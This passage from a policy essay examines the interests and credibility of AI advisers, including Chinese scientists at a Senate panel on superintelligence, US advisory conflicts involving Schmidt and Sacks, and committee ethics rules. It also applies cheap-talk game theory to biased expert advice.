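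A chatbot can pass a Chinese safety assessment by refusing to discuss the Communist Party's history, but that doesn't show whether it would help someone make a pathogen. A senator who heard only Xue's description might think that China already requires the kind of safety test that Tegmark wants for American companies. Chinese institutions do test models for dangerous abilities, but this was not the main purpose of the 2023 rules.

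Xue had only a few minutes, and Sanders did not press him. The advisory post probably did not cause the omission. Few professors at a Chinese state university would raise political censorship with an American senator on a livestream, whether or not they sat on a government committee. The limit probably comes from working in China, so inviting a Chinese academic without a post would not have removed it.

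### Warnings of extinction

Zeng has gone further than his government for years. In 2023 he signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, according to MIRI. That May he was one of three Chinese experts among the more than 370 signatories of the statement on extinction risk, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). He then told the UN Security Council that AI could replace humanity and cause its extinction.

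The government's position was milder. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council the same year that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments," quoted in a summary of a MIRI memo. In November 2023 China joined other governments in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. By September 2025 a Chinese standards committee had included loss of control in its AI safety framework. The government moved closer to Zeng's position over these years while his own changed little, which is hard to explain if he simply repeats what officials say.

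This does not show that he could say anything he liked. A scientist who warns about AI in general blames no Chinese company or official, and helps China look responsible abroad. The authorities have let other favored scientists give similar warnings at home. Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," according to Singer and colleagues. Scientists who give such warnings can also expect praise from their employers. Yao's university, Tsinghua, announced in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* that its experts had joined a 2026 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists.

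### The superintelligence statement

A call to prohibit superintelligence is harder to reconcile with Chinese policy, which treats AI as a source of economic growth. The Future of Life Institute, an American organization that Tegmark heads, released such a call on October 22, 2025. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories want the prohibition to last until there is strong public support for superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Nobody can say when, or whether, these conditions will be met.

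The evidence that Xue and Zeng signed the superintelligence statement is thin, and rests mainly on a remark Zeng made at the Sanders panel. In loosely worded English, he referred to the statement "raised by the colleagues here," named Tegmark, Xue and himself, and then said "when we say that we should stop superintelligence." He seems to have meant that all three had signed, but he did not say "signed." The signatories named in Hardin's announcement do not include Xue or Zeng. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* highlighted two Chinese signatories, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who is also at Tsinghua.

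Zeng is the more likely of the two to have signed. He had signed similar appeals before, and he told Sanders that he had said "on the web" that no one has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue has been more cautious. TechNode did not list him among the Chinese signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, though he had put his name to two statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety and to the 2024 article in *Science*. He did not mention a halt in his answers to Sanders, and his institute's news report on the panel left out the superintelligence statement. A colleague's remark is a risky basis for citing Xue as a supporter of a prohibition.

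Apart from the signature, Zeng expressed support for slowing down in a *China Daily* interview, published two and a half months before the panel under the headline "Better slow than sorry." He told a commentator from *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, that safety must come first even if it makes a model less capable, and that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. In a note, the editor mentioned the open letter without saying whether Zeng had signed it, and added that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

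The interview is useful because it lets us compare what he told a Chinese commentator with what he told Senator Sanders. He told both that superintelligence might turn out altruistic or malevolent, and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. So he was not urging caution on Americans while telling his compatriots to press ahead. The main difference was in presentation. *China Daily* also had him praising a "community with a shared future for humanity," one of Xi's favorite slogans, which he did not use when he explained his views on superintelligence to Sanders.

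A ban of the kind Zeng supports would apply to the Chinese company Alibaba as well as to OpenAI, though he did not mention Alibaba to Sanders. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced in September 2025 that the company was working toward artificial superintelligence.

### Beijing's answer in September 2026

Five months after the panel, in an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous and called for continued restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

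NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* described the ministry's statement as a rejection of calls to slow down. If so, Zeng's views had become unwelcome in Beijing. The ministry also called for "open and inclusive" AI development, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on the most advanced AI.

The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times supports a narrower reading, because it presented the ministry's remarks as a reply to Amodei's demand that Washington curb Chinese AI. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* granted that the essay was about safety on the surface, but dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Beijing would probably have objected to the chip restrictions whatever it thought about the pace of development. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety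 could look like while Washington restricts its access to computing power.

The narrower reading is more convincing, because Guo's quoted words do not address whether companies should slow down. But neither Guo nor the *Global Times* endorsed a slowdown without chip restrictions, as a government persuaded by Zeng might have done. Zeng's position therefore still went beyond official policy in September, but did not clearly contradict it.

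Zeng's statements after the ministry spoke would be better evidence of his freedom than his earlier ones. If he kept calling for a halt after the government had plainly rejected one, he would be taking a real risk. If he stopped, he may have been pressured, but he might also have changed his mind or decided that private advice would achieve more.

### Zeng's call for independence

At the panel, Zeng called for scientists to keep "a very independent role", which is striking because, according to Fox News, he told TIME that he was highly involved in policymaking. An adviser can still judge evidence honestly, and many governments rely on scientists who try to, but it is harder for advisers to judge policies they helped write independently of their own role.

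Zeng seems to have had a different threat to independence in mind, since his complaints at the panel were mostly about companies. He said they wanted people to believe that AI has real understanding and perhaps even consciousness, and he warned against building AI to serve a "tech empire." When he spoke about the Chinese government, he praised its new chatbot rules. By his standard, scientists should not tailor their findings to a company's profits, but he did not say what they should do when their findings embarrass a ministry.

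Zeng's own institute could answer that question through its work. Suppose it tested a popular Chinese model and found that the model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. If it published the result, named the company and kept its funding, that would be much stronger evidence of independence than another signature on an international statement. Foreign researchers could run the same tests instead of relying on Zeng's account of the results.

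## The interests of American and international advisers, and the rules that manage them

American lawmakers consult people with ties to AI companies far more often than they consult Chinese professors. Many American advisers work for, own shares in or receive research funding from these companies, or run organizations that promote a cause. Critics of the Sanders panel have interests too. Andreessen, who called the Chinese involvement "concerning," co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and helps finance a political group opposed to strict AI regulation. If Xue's post is a reason to discount his praise for Chinese regulation, Andreessen's investments are also a reason to discount his warnings about American regulation.

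### Employers, donors and causes

University researchers often depend on funding from the industry they advise on. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the public records of computer scientists at four leading North American universities for *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), and found that most of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. A grant need not change what a researcher finds, but a researcher who hopes for another has a reason to avoid questions that would annoy the donor.

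Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of some staff at the White House science office under Biden, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), which drew on reporting by Politico. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

Advocacy groups, unlike these advisers, make their purpose public. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute campaigns openly for limits on AI and names its main donors on its website. Some donors have interests of their own. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research in 2015. In 2023 he signed its call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and founded xAI, an AI company that started well behind its competitors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic.

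A pause could have helped Musk's new company. A halt to superintelligence, however, would probably reduce the value of Tallinn's shares, so his investment is a poor explanation for the institute's position. Tegmark's interest is more obvious, because an organization that raises money to fight a danger needs the public to keep worrying about it. The same is true of Krueger's Evitable.

### The National Security Commission on AI

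Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend policy to Congress and the president. Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which compete for defense contracts. The commission urged the government to spend much more on AI research to compete with China. Schmidt was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, a company that makes AI for the military, and held stakes in other AI firms. His financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far more than any other commissioner's, but the government withheld all of it from the public, according to Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC, a research and advocacy group, had sued the commission.

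Schmidt also had money in China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) cites tax filings showing that his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund in 2019, while he chaired the commission. The fund invests through Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group that, according to the article, has many holdings in Chinese AI companies. The article also describes emails in which a member of Schmidt's private staff asked commission employees to suggest people for Schmidt to meet in China "in a personal capacity." Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from using government staff for private business.

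Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond. Quartz reported that a Hillhouse spokesperson denied there were any Chinese AI companies in the portfolio. The Tech Transparency Project, which made the criticism, grew out of an earlier campaign about Google that Oracle had helped fund while it was in a court fight with Google.

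Schmidt's American investments stood to gain from the public spending he recommended and the light regulation he favored. In 2021 he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" before regulating AI. But his Chinese investment would have lost value if Washington had acted harshly on his warnings about China. That investment is therefore weak evidence that he exaggerated the Chinese threat, and much stronger evidence that Congress and the public knew too little about their adviser.

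They also knew little about what the commission was doing. EPIC counted more than a dozen meetings and over 100 briefings in six months, nearly all of them secret (Levine, 2020, *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). EPIC sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to past government records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to meet in the open. After a first ruling that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, its lawyers argued that the Federal Advisory Committee Act could not also apply. In *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that both did, and the commission had to open its meetings after more than a year of work.

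### The White House in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump made his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a "special government employee," a category meant for temporary experts, who may work no more than 130 days a year. The White House granted him waivers from the criminal conflict-of-interest law so that he could keep investments his decisions might affect. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, according to Michigan Public (2025).

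In late 2025 The New York Times reported that David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, though he had earlier claimed to have sold most of his AI assets. The consumer group Public Citizen recounted the report in *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* and called on him to resign. Sacks said the newspaper had spent months on accusations it could not support, and his lawyers said it had ignored the ethics guidance in his case, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). Dozens of his friends in the technology industry also defended him.

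The number of stakes makes the case against Sacks look stronger than it is, because so many companies now use AI that "ties to AI" covers a large part of any technology investor's portfolio. A list of holdings also does not show that Sacks chose a policy to profit from it. But the waivers do not resolve the criticism, because they protect him from prosecution and leave his financial interest in place. Sanders and other lawmakers had already questioned Sacks about his conflicts and his 130-day limit in a September 2025 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

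In March 2026 the White House named new members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Sacks as a co-chair. They included Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Huang has argued publicly against export controls, which cost Nvidia sales in China. His position on the controls is close to Beijing's, though his reasons are commercial.

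### Whether the cases are equivalent

Few of these Americans could advise on AI if having a stake disqualified an adviser. Some have far more money at stake than a Tsinghua professor probably has. Critics of the panel can still argue that the Chinese case differs in who can punish the adviser, who can contradict him, what the public can find out about him, and whether he can quit and say why.

Americans also get punished for saying unwelcome things. Until 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized when reporters exposed the terms, and the company dropped them. In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. Unlike Gao Shanwen, the Chinese economist who questioned his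 country's growth rate, she could still speak in public, and she discussed her dismissal in a lecture the following month. An American employer can take away a job and perhaps some shares, while the Chinese state can also stop a scholar from publishing, traveling or finding another university job.

American experts also often contradict one another. In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, argued that AI could threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not. A listener who suspected that Meta's interests had influenced LeCun could hear the opposing case in the same debate. Chinese experts disagree in public about diplomacy, but much less about how well their own government regulates AI. The Sanders panel made little use of this American advantage,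 since all four speakers agreed about the danger.

American advisers do not clearly disclose more than Chinese ones. Anyone could look up Xue's and Zeng's posts before the panel, while Schmidt's 38 pages stayed secret. But Americans have ways to force information out. EPIC went to court, the Tech Transparency Project read tax filings and government emails, and the Times investigated Sacks. Outsiders have no comparable way to learn whether Xue's committee pays its members or what officials ask of them.

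The clearest difference is that people can speak more freely after resigning from an AI company, while a Chinese expert who left a government committee would still live under the same restrictions on speech and travel. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Euronews (2026) noted that employees were leaving AI companies when the UN approved its new scientific panel on AI in February 2026.

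The cases are therefore not equivalent, mainly because American advisers' errors are easier to expose, though their motives are not necessarily purer.

### American rules on committees

The people who know most about AI usually build it, invest in it or campaign about it, so no government could get advice on it only from people with nothing to gain. Institutions try to limit the damage these interests can do by excluding some people, balancing others against each other and making members declare their ties.

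The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 relies mainly on balance and openness. Its current text, in U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), covers groups that advise the president or federal agencies. These committees only advise, and officials make the decisions. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and safeguards must keep whoever appoints the committee, or any special interest, from improperly influencing its advice. The committee must announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make its papers available. Officials may close a meeting, for instance to protect secrets, but must give their reasons in writing. A federal official must attend every meeting and can adjourn it.

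The Act has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. Most committee members count as special government employees, so the general criminal law on conflicts applies to them. But the official who appoints a member can grant an exemption if the need for that person outweighs the risk. Agencies can also appoint someone as the "representative" of an interest, such as an industry or a labor union, and representatives do not go through the same conflict-of-interest review. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that some agencies had been naming experts as representatives of their fields. This avoided the review, even though the experts were supposed to advise on behalf of the government.

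The Act applies to groups, so it did not cover Sacks as an individual White House adviser. It also did not cover the one-evening Sanders panel, because Sanders is a legislator. If the Act had covered the panel, the panel would have been hard to call balanced, since all four speakers feared superintelligence.

Xue and Zeng probably could not join a federal committee. The Justice Department has concluded that the Constitution bars an agent of a foreign government from serving on one unless Congress consents, though lawyers might argue about whether a professor on a Chinese expert committee is such an agent. But under the Act, interested people may appear before a committee or send it a statement, subject to reasonable rules. American law thus distinguishes between hearing from someone and giving him a share in the committee's conclusions. The critics who accused Sanders of letting China decide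 American policy overlooked this distinction, since his guests were in the position of witnesses.

The US National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, have a stricter rule on money. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) bars a person from a committee if its work could directly and predictably affect his finances, or those of a company that employs him or pays him for advice. Investments worth less than $15,000 do not count. The Academies can make an exception if they cannot find an available person with the necessary expertise and no conflict, but they must publish the exception.

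The policy is more lenient toward strong opinions. Members may hold them if they are open to evidence that could change their minds, and the Academies may add someone who disagrees. Members must also disclose their published views and any relevant relationships from the past five years, including work for organizations that have taken a public position on a central issue.

Schmidt would probably have failed this test for a study of federal AI spending. Tegmark would probably have passed if he disclosed his role at the Future of Life Institute. Xue and Zeng would perhaps have passed too, because an unpaid seat on a foreign government's committee has to be disclosed but is not a financial conflict. The policy would then treat Tegmark's institute and a Chinese ministry in much the same way. This is a gap in the policy, which does not cover whether an organization could punish a member for disagreeing.

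Federal law gives the Academies a reason to follow such rules, because agencies may not use a committee's advice unless the Academies meet legal standards on conflicts, balance and independence from the agency. But the law requires only that the Academies make their "best efforts" to avoid conflicts. POGO (2021), a watchdog that investigates the federal government, argued that the new policy still let people with troubling interests onto committees and that undisclosed conflicts had already damaged the Academies' advice.

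### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

International bodies must manage governments' interests as well as companies'. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity," meaning they do not represent their governments or employers. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The panel summarizes research on civilian AI each year and may not prescribe policy.

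Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved the final list by 117 votes to 2. Euronews reported that China voted in favor and that the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The limit of two keeps any one country from dominating the panel. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue but Questions Linger Over Inclusion* objected that the limit might exclude talented people, which is likely when so many leading researchers work in two countries. The rule on personal capacity is harder to enforce. Governments could nominate candidates, and Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington lists government among the members' backgrounds. A member who works for a ministry may promise to speak for himself, but the ministry can still decide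 his next promotion. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures, and it does not specify what should happen when one reveals a serious conflict.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts worked on its first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. Some 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The nominees commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Zeng, China's nominee, could point out a mistake or argue for a different emphasis, but the writers could ignore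 him if he was only defending Chinese policy.

Governments on the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each report line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but it also gives each government a chance to weaken the wording. The AI report has less of this political commitment, but its writers are more independent.

The writers still have their own interests under this design. The British government set up the report and provides its secretariat. Bengio, the chairman, has signed public appeals about the dangers of AI, and his nonprofit, LawZero, has received money from the Future of Life Institute and from Schmidt's philanthropy. A reader might reasonably worry that he would favor alarming evidence. But the report's senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, and the text describes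 where experts disagree.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished advisers more by what they do with a decision-maker's options than by what they own. An issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to a single policy, while an honest broker sets out the range, and sometimes adds to it, so that the decision-maker can choose according to his own values. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (Pielke 2007), he called advocacy a noble role in a democracy. His main worry was "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as though it followed from the science.

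Tegmark and Krueger were open advocates at the Capitol, so Sanders's audience knew what they wanted and could look elsewhere for opposing views. Zeng is harder to classify. He openly supported a halt to superintelligence, which is ordinary advocacy, but he also presented the speakers as voices of science, and science alone cannot settle whether to halt. Xue may have come close to stealth advocacy when he described the Chinese rules he had helped to design as balanced.

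None of the four speakers acted as an honest broker, who would have compared a halt with licensing, mandatory testing, legal liability for harm and leaving the industry alone, and explained the possible drawbacks of each. It would be unfair to blame them, because Sanders had invited them to warn about a danger.

In his review of the book, *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Bruce L. R. Smith called the honest broker "a unicorn" and argued that policymakers assume everyone has an interest and do not mind. He recalled asking the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they consulted most. Both named their favorite lobbyist, who would lose his reputation if he misled them.

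Smith's criticism works better against individuals than against institutions. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* describes the honest broker as having no stake in the outcome, which few people could claim. But in a later online series on the book, Pielke acknowledged that one person can rarely play this role and recommended giving it to a committee. Members with different interests can produce a fair list of options if each insists on including those the others would leave out. Congress once had an organization for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and its reports usually set out options without choosing among them. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

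## What can be learned from an adviser with an interest

The congressional staff directors in Smith's story each relied on a lobbyist and knew what that lobbyist wanted. Someone who knows an adviser's interest can learn from him, because the two usually want some of the same things. A Chinese scientist may want Americans to be a little more cautious about AI than they would otherwise be, but he also doesn't want them to overlook a danger that could reach China.

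In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser like this can convey through cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker, bind nobody and can't be checked. They found that the listener can learn a good deal, but only in rough terms, and that she can learn more when she and the adviser want similar things.

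### A model of biased advice

Let x be the true danger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adviser knows x, but the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. She chooses a level of precaution and wants it to equal x, while the adviser wants it to equal x + b, where b is his bias, which she knows. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the level she chooses and the level they want.

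Suppose b is 0.05, so the adviser always wants slightly more precaution than the listener. Without advice, the listener's best choice is 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833.

The adviser cannot credibly give the person he advises a precise estimate of the danger. If she believed every figure, he would say 0.45 when the danger was 0.40. If she expected this and subtracted 0.05, he would add 0.10. He can still inform her with rough categories, because to exaggerate he would have to move up a whole category, which usually produces more precaution than even he wants.

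With b = 0.05, three messages are possible. "Low" means that x is below about 0.133, "medium" that it is between 0.133 and 0.467, and "high" that it is above 0.467. The listener responds with the midpoint of each range, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. When x is exactly 0.133, the adviser wants 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so he is indifferent between "low" and "medium." He prefers "low" when x is any lower and "medium" when it is a little higher. The same holds for "medium" and "high" at 0.467, where he wants 0.517, halfway between 0.3 and 0.733, so he has no reason to lie about which range x is in.

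Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from Columbia University, derives the general rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, which here means 0.2 longer. With three messages, if the lowest range has length L, then L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, so L is about 0.133. Four messages would require 4L + 1.2 = 1, which makes L negative, so the adviser cannot use more than three.

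The listener's expected loss is the sum of the cubes of the three lengths, divided by 12. It comes to about 0.0159, roughly 81 percent less than she would lose without advice.

The table shows how this changes with the size of the bias. The figures for a bias of 0.025 come from *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), and those for 0.1 come from *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007).

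| Adviser's bias (b) | Distinct messages | Boundaries between them | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells her nothing | none | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.25, even two messages are too many, because the upper range would have to be longer than the lower one by 1, the length of the whole scale.

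The range for "high" is also four times as wide as the range for "low," so a listener who hears "low" is off by at most 0.067, while one who hears "high" may be off by as much as 0.267. An adviser suspected of overstating danger is therefore most precise when he reports that it is low, and one suspected of understating danger is most precise when he reports that it is high. Likewise, an adviser who wants Americans to think well of Chinese regulation tells them most when he criticizes it, so Sanders would have learned more from a single named flaw than from Xue's general praise.

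The listener's suspicion hurts the adviser too. Blume and colleagues note that his expected loss is hers plus b squared, or 0.0184 here. If he could commit to telling the exact truth, he would lose only 0.0025. An adviser with a small bias therefore has a selfish reason to offer proof.

If the listener ignores everything the adviser says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he talks at random, she is right to ignore him. Economists call this outcome "babbling," and it is always possible in cheap talk, even between people who want nearly the same thing. A lawmaker who decides in advance to disregard every Chinese adviser may therefore get uninformative advice.

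Communication also depends on both sides understanding the messages in the same way. Dean jokes that the adviser could use the names of football teams as messages. If an American and a Chinese expert mean different things by "loss of control," a sincere warning can mislead, so the Munich participants were right to spend time on the term.

These numbers illustrate how bias limits advice. They are not estimates for any real adviser, and nobody knows what b would be for Xue or Zeng. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* provides some laboratory evidence for the general pattern. Messages became less informative as senders' and receivers' preferences diverged, but the most informative outcome the theory allows did not explain the results.

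The cutoff at 0.25 also applies only to a single statement that arrives intact. Blume and colleagues showed that an adviser with a bias of up to 0.5 can convey some information if messages occasionally fail to arrive as sent. A listener who allows for such errors reacts less strongly to a report of low danger, so an adviser who wants more precaution is less reluctant to send one. They also describe work by Krishna and Morgan in which a two-way conversation usually conveys more than a single statement does. The adviser gives a rough answer first, and chance partly decides whether he will say more. Because he dislikes that uncertainty, he reveals more at the start. This is a modest argument for questioning an expert at length instead of hearing prepared answers.

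### Unknown bias and reputation

In practice, listeners seldom know how biased an adviser is. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an adviser who might either share the listener's aims or always push for the same decision, whatever the facts.

Suppose, in his model, that a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real and that the adviser's evidence about it is right 90 percent of the time. The listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is honest, and if he is biased, he always warns her. A reassurance can come only from an honest adviser, so it lowers her estimate of the danger from 50 percent to 10 percent. A warning could come from either kind, so it raises her estimate only to about 63 percent, compared with 90 percent if she were sure he was honest.

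The listener's doubts create a further problem if the adviser expects to advise her again. Biased advisers warn more often, so each warning makes him look more biased, even if it proves correct. An honest adviser may therefore play down a real danger to protect his reputation. If he cares enough about his reputation, he conveys no information. Morris gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem sympathetic to communism. An American China specialist who believes that Beijing would honor a particular agreement may hesitate to say so for a similar reason.

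Reputation can also help the listener. A biased adviser who wants her to believe him later has a reason to exaggerate less now, and she can learn from his early advice which kind of adviser he is. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

A Chinese expert who admits to a flaw in his country's regulation may gain Americans' trust but lose that of officials in Beijing. A private meeting eases this conflict because he can be frank without everyone hearing, but it also excludes outsiders who might correct him.

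Some experts care mainly about looking well informed. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) shows in a model that such an expert can credibly convey the direction of what he knows but not its strength. Listeners should perhaps keep this limit in mind when interpreting the numbers given at the Sanders panel. Krueger's figure of more than 50 percent shows that he thinks the risk is very serious, but it would be unwise to base policy on the difference between his figure and Tegmark's.

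### Two advisers

A second adviser helps most when he wants to push the listener the other way. Suppose an optimist, who always wants less precaution than the listener, speaks first, and an alarmist with a bias of 0.05 can then object. In the equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan constructed, the listener accepts the optimist's figure unless the alarmist names one at least 0.1 higher, which is twice his own bias.

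If the true danger is 0.4, the alarmist would like 0.45. If the optimist reports 0.4, the lowest figure the alarmist could get by objecting is 0.5, which is just as far from 0.45, so he lets the report stand. But if the optimist reports 0.3, the alarmist can object, name 0.45 and get it. The optimist would then end up with more precaution than if he had told the truth, so he reports 0.4.

The listener learns the exact danger whenever it is below 0.9. Above that point, the alarmist cannot name a figure 0.1 higher because the scale ends at 1, so the listener learns only that the danger is between 0.9 and 1. Her expected loss falls to less than 0.0001. She would learn nothing from two extremists, each with a bias of at least 0.5, even if they disagreed. The published version, *A Model Of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), reported that a longer debate in which advisers can rebut each other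 may reveal the truth completely.

Consulting two advisers who are biased in the same direction is no better than consulting only the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, one adviser has a bias of 0.025 and the other has a bias of 0.11. The listener's loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the first. If she lets both influence her, her loss is at least 0.0247, because each adviser knows that the other will go along with some exaggeration.

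All four speakers at the Sanders panel wanted more caution about superintelligence, so an engineer from an AI company who had seen the same evidence and wanted less regulation would have been a better check on Zeng than Krueger was. However, the problem is smaller than in the model, where both advisers know exactly the same facts. Xue knew things about Chinese government that the other speakers did not, so the panel could learn from him even where everyone agreed.

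### Checkable claims and costly signals

All this changes if the adviser can hide information but cannot lie about it. The economist Paul Milgrom, who helped develop the theory, discusses sellers with verifiable information in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008). The same reasoning applies to laboratories. Suppose five of them have tested their own models for dangerous faults, and each may publish its result or keep quiet. The laboratory with the safest model publishes. Observers then think worse of the four that stay silent, so the second safest publishes too, and so on until only the laboratory with the least safe model is silent, and observers can infer that its result was the worst.

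A listener can treat unexplained silence as bad news, but only if she knows that the tests took place and publishing is easy. If a government forbids publication, even a laboratory with an excellent result stays silent. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that adding an informant can leave the listener worse off when disclosure is costly, because each informant may reveal less when others might speak.

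Most claims are somewhere between pure cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with this middle ground, where an adviser can lie but faces consequences for it. For example, a law professor who misdescribes a published statute risks embarrassment when a colleague reads it.

An adviser can also send a costly signal, an act or statement that would do an insincere adviser more harm than good. Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 units of goodwill by convincing foreigners that its model is safe. If the model is safe, letting outsiders test it takes 2 units of staff time. If it is unsafe, the public failure raises the total loss to 15, so only a laboratory that trusts its model will invite the testers. A lavish safety conference might also cost 2 units, but a careless laboratory would pay the same amount, so hosting one doesn't show that a laboratory's model is safe.

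The distinction between sincerity and accuracy matters when an expert makes a sacrifice for what he says. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was good evidence that he sincerely wanted to speak freely, but it could not show that his forecasts about AI were accurate.

### Four claims an expert might make

Suppose a Chinese expert tells an American delegation that a popular open model gave dangerous help with a biology question in 30 of 100 attempts. Until someone repeats the test, the Americans have only his word and the knowledge that a lie would be easy to expose. If an American laboratory runs the same prompts on the same version of the model and gets a similar result, they can rely on the finding almost completely. The laboratory needs the exact settings and the rules for grading answers, and its graders should not know which result would support him.

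Repeating the expert's test leaves two questions open. The test may not measure how much a model would help a criminal, since an alarming answer can be useless in practice. The expert may also have tested ten models and mentioned only the one that suited him. The delegation should ask for a list of all the tests, including those that found nothing, and test other models of its own choosing.

An expert's description of what a published Chinese law says deserves substantial weight. The delegation can ask for the title and article number, then have someone who reads Chinese and has no connection to the expert check the wording. It should also ask what other parts of the law require, because Xue's account of the 2023 rules on generative AI misquoted nothing but left out their focus on political content.

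How officials apply the law is harder to find out. Foreign researchers can ask which agency enforces it, when that agency last refused to approve a product, and whether it published its reasons. They can also test chatbots that officials have approved. If these readily give instructions that the law appears to forbid, the law is weaker in practice than its text suggests. An expert's claim that a rule works well deserves little weight if the expert cannot name a case in which it changed what a company did.

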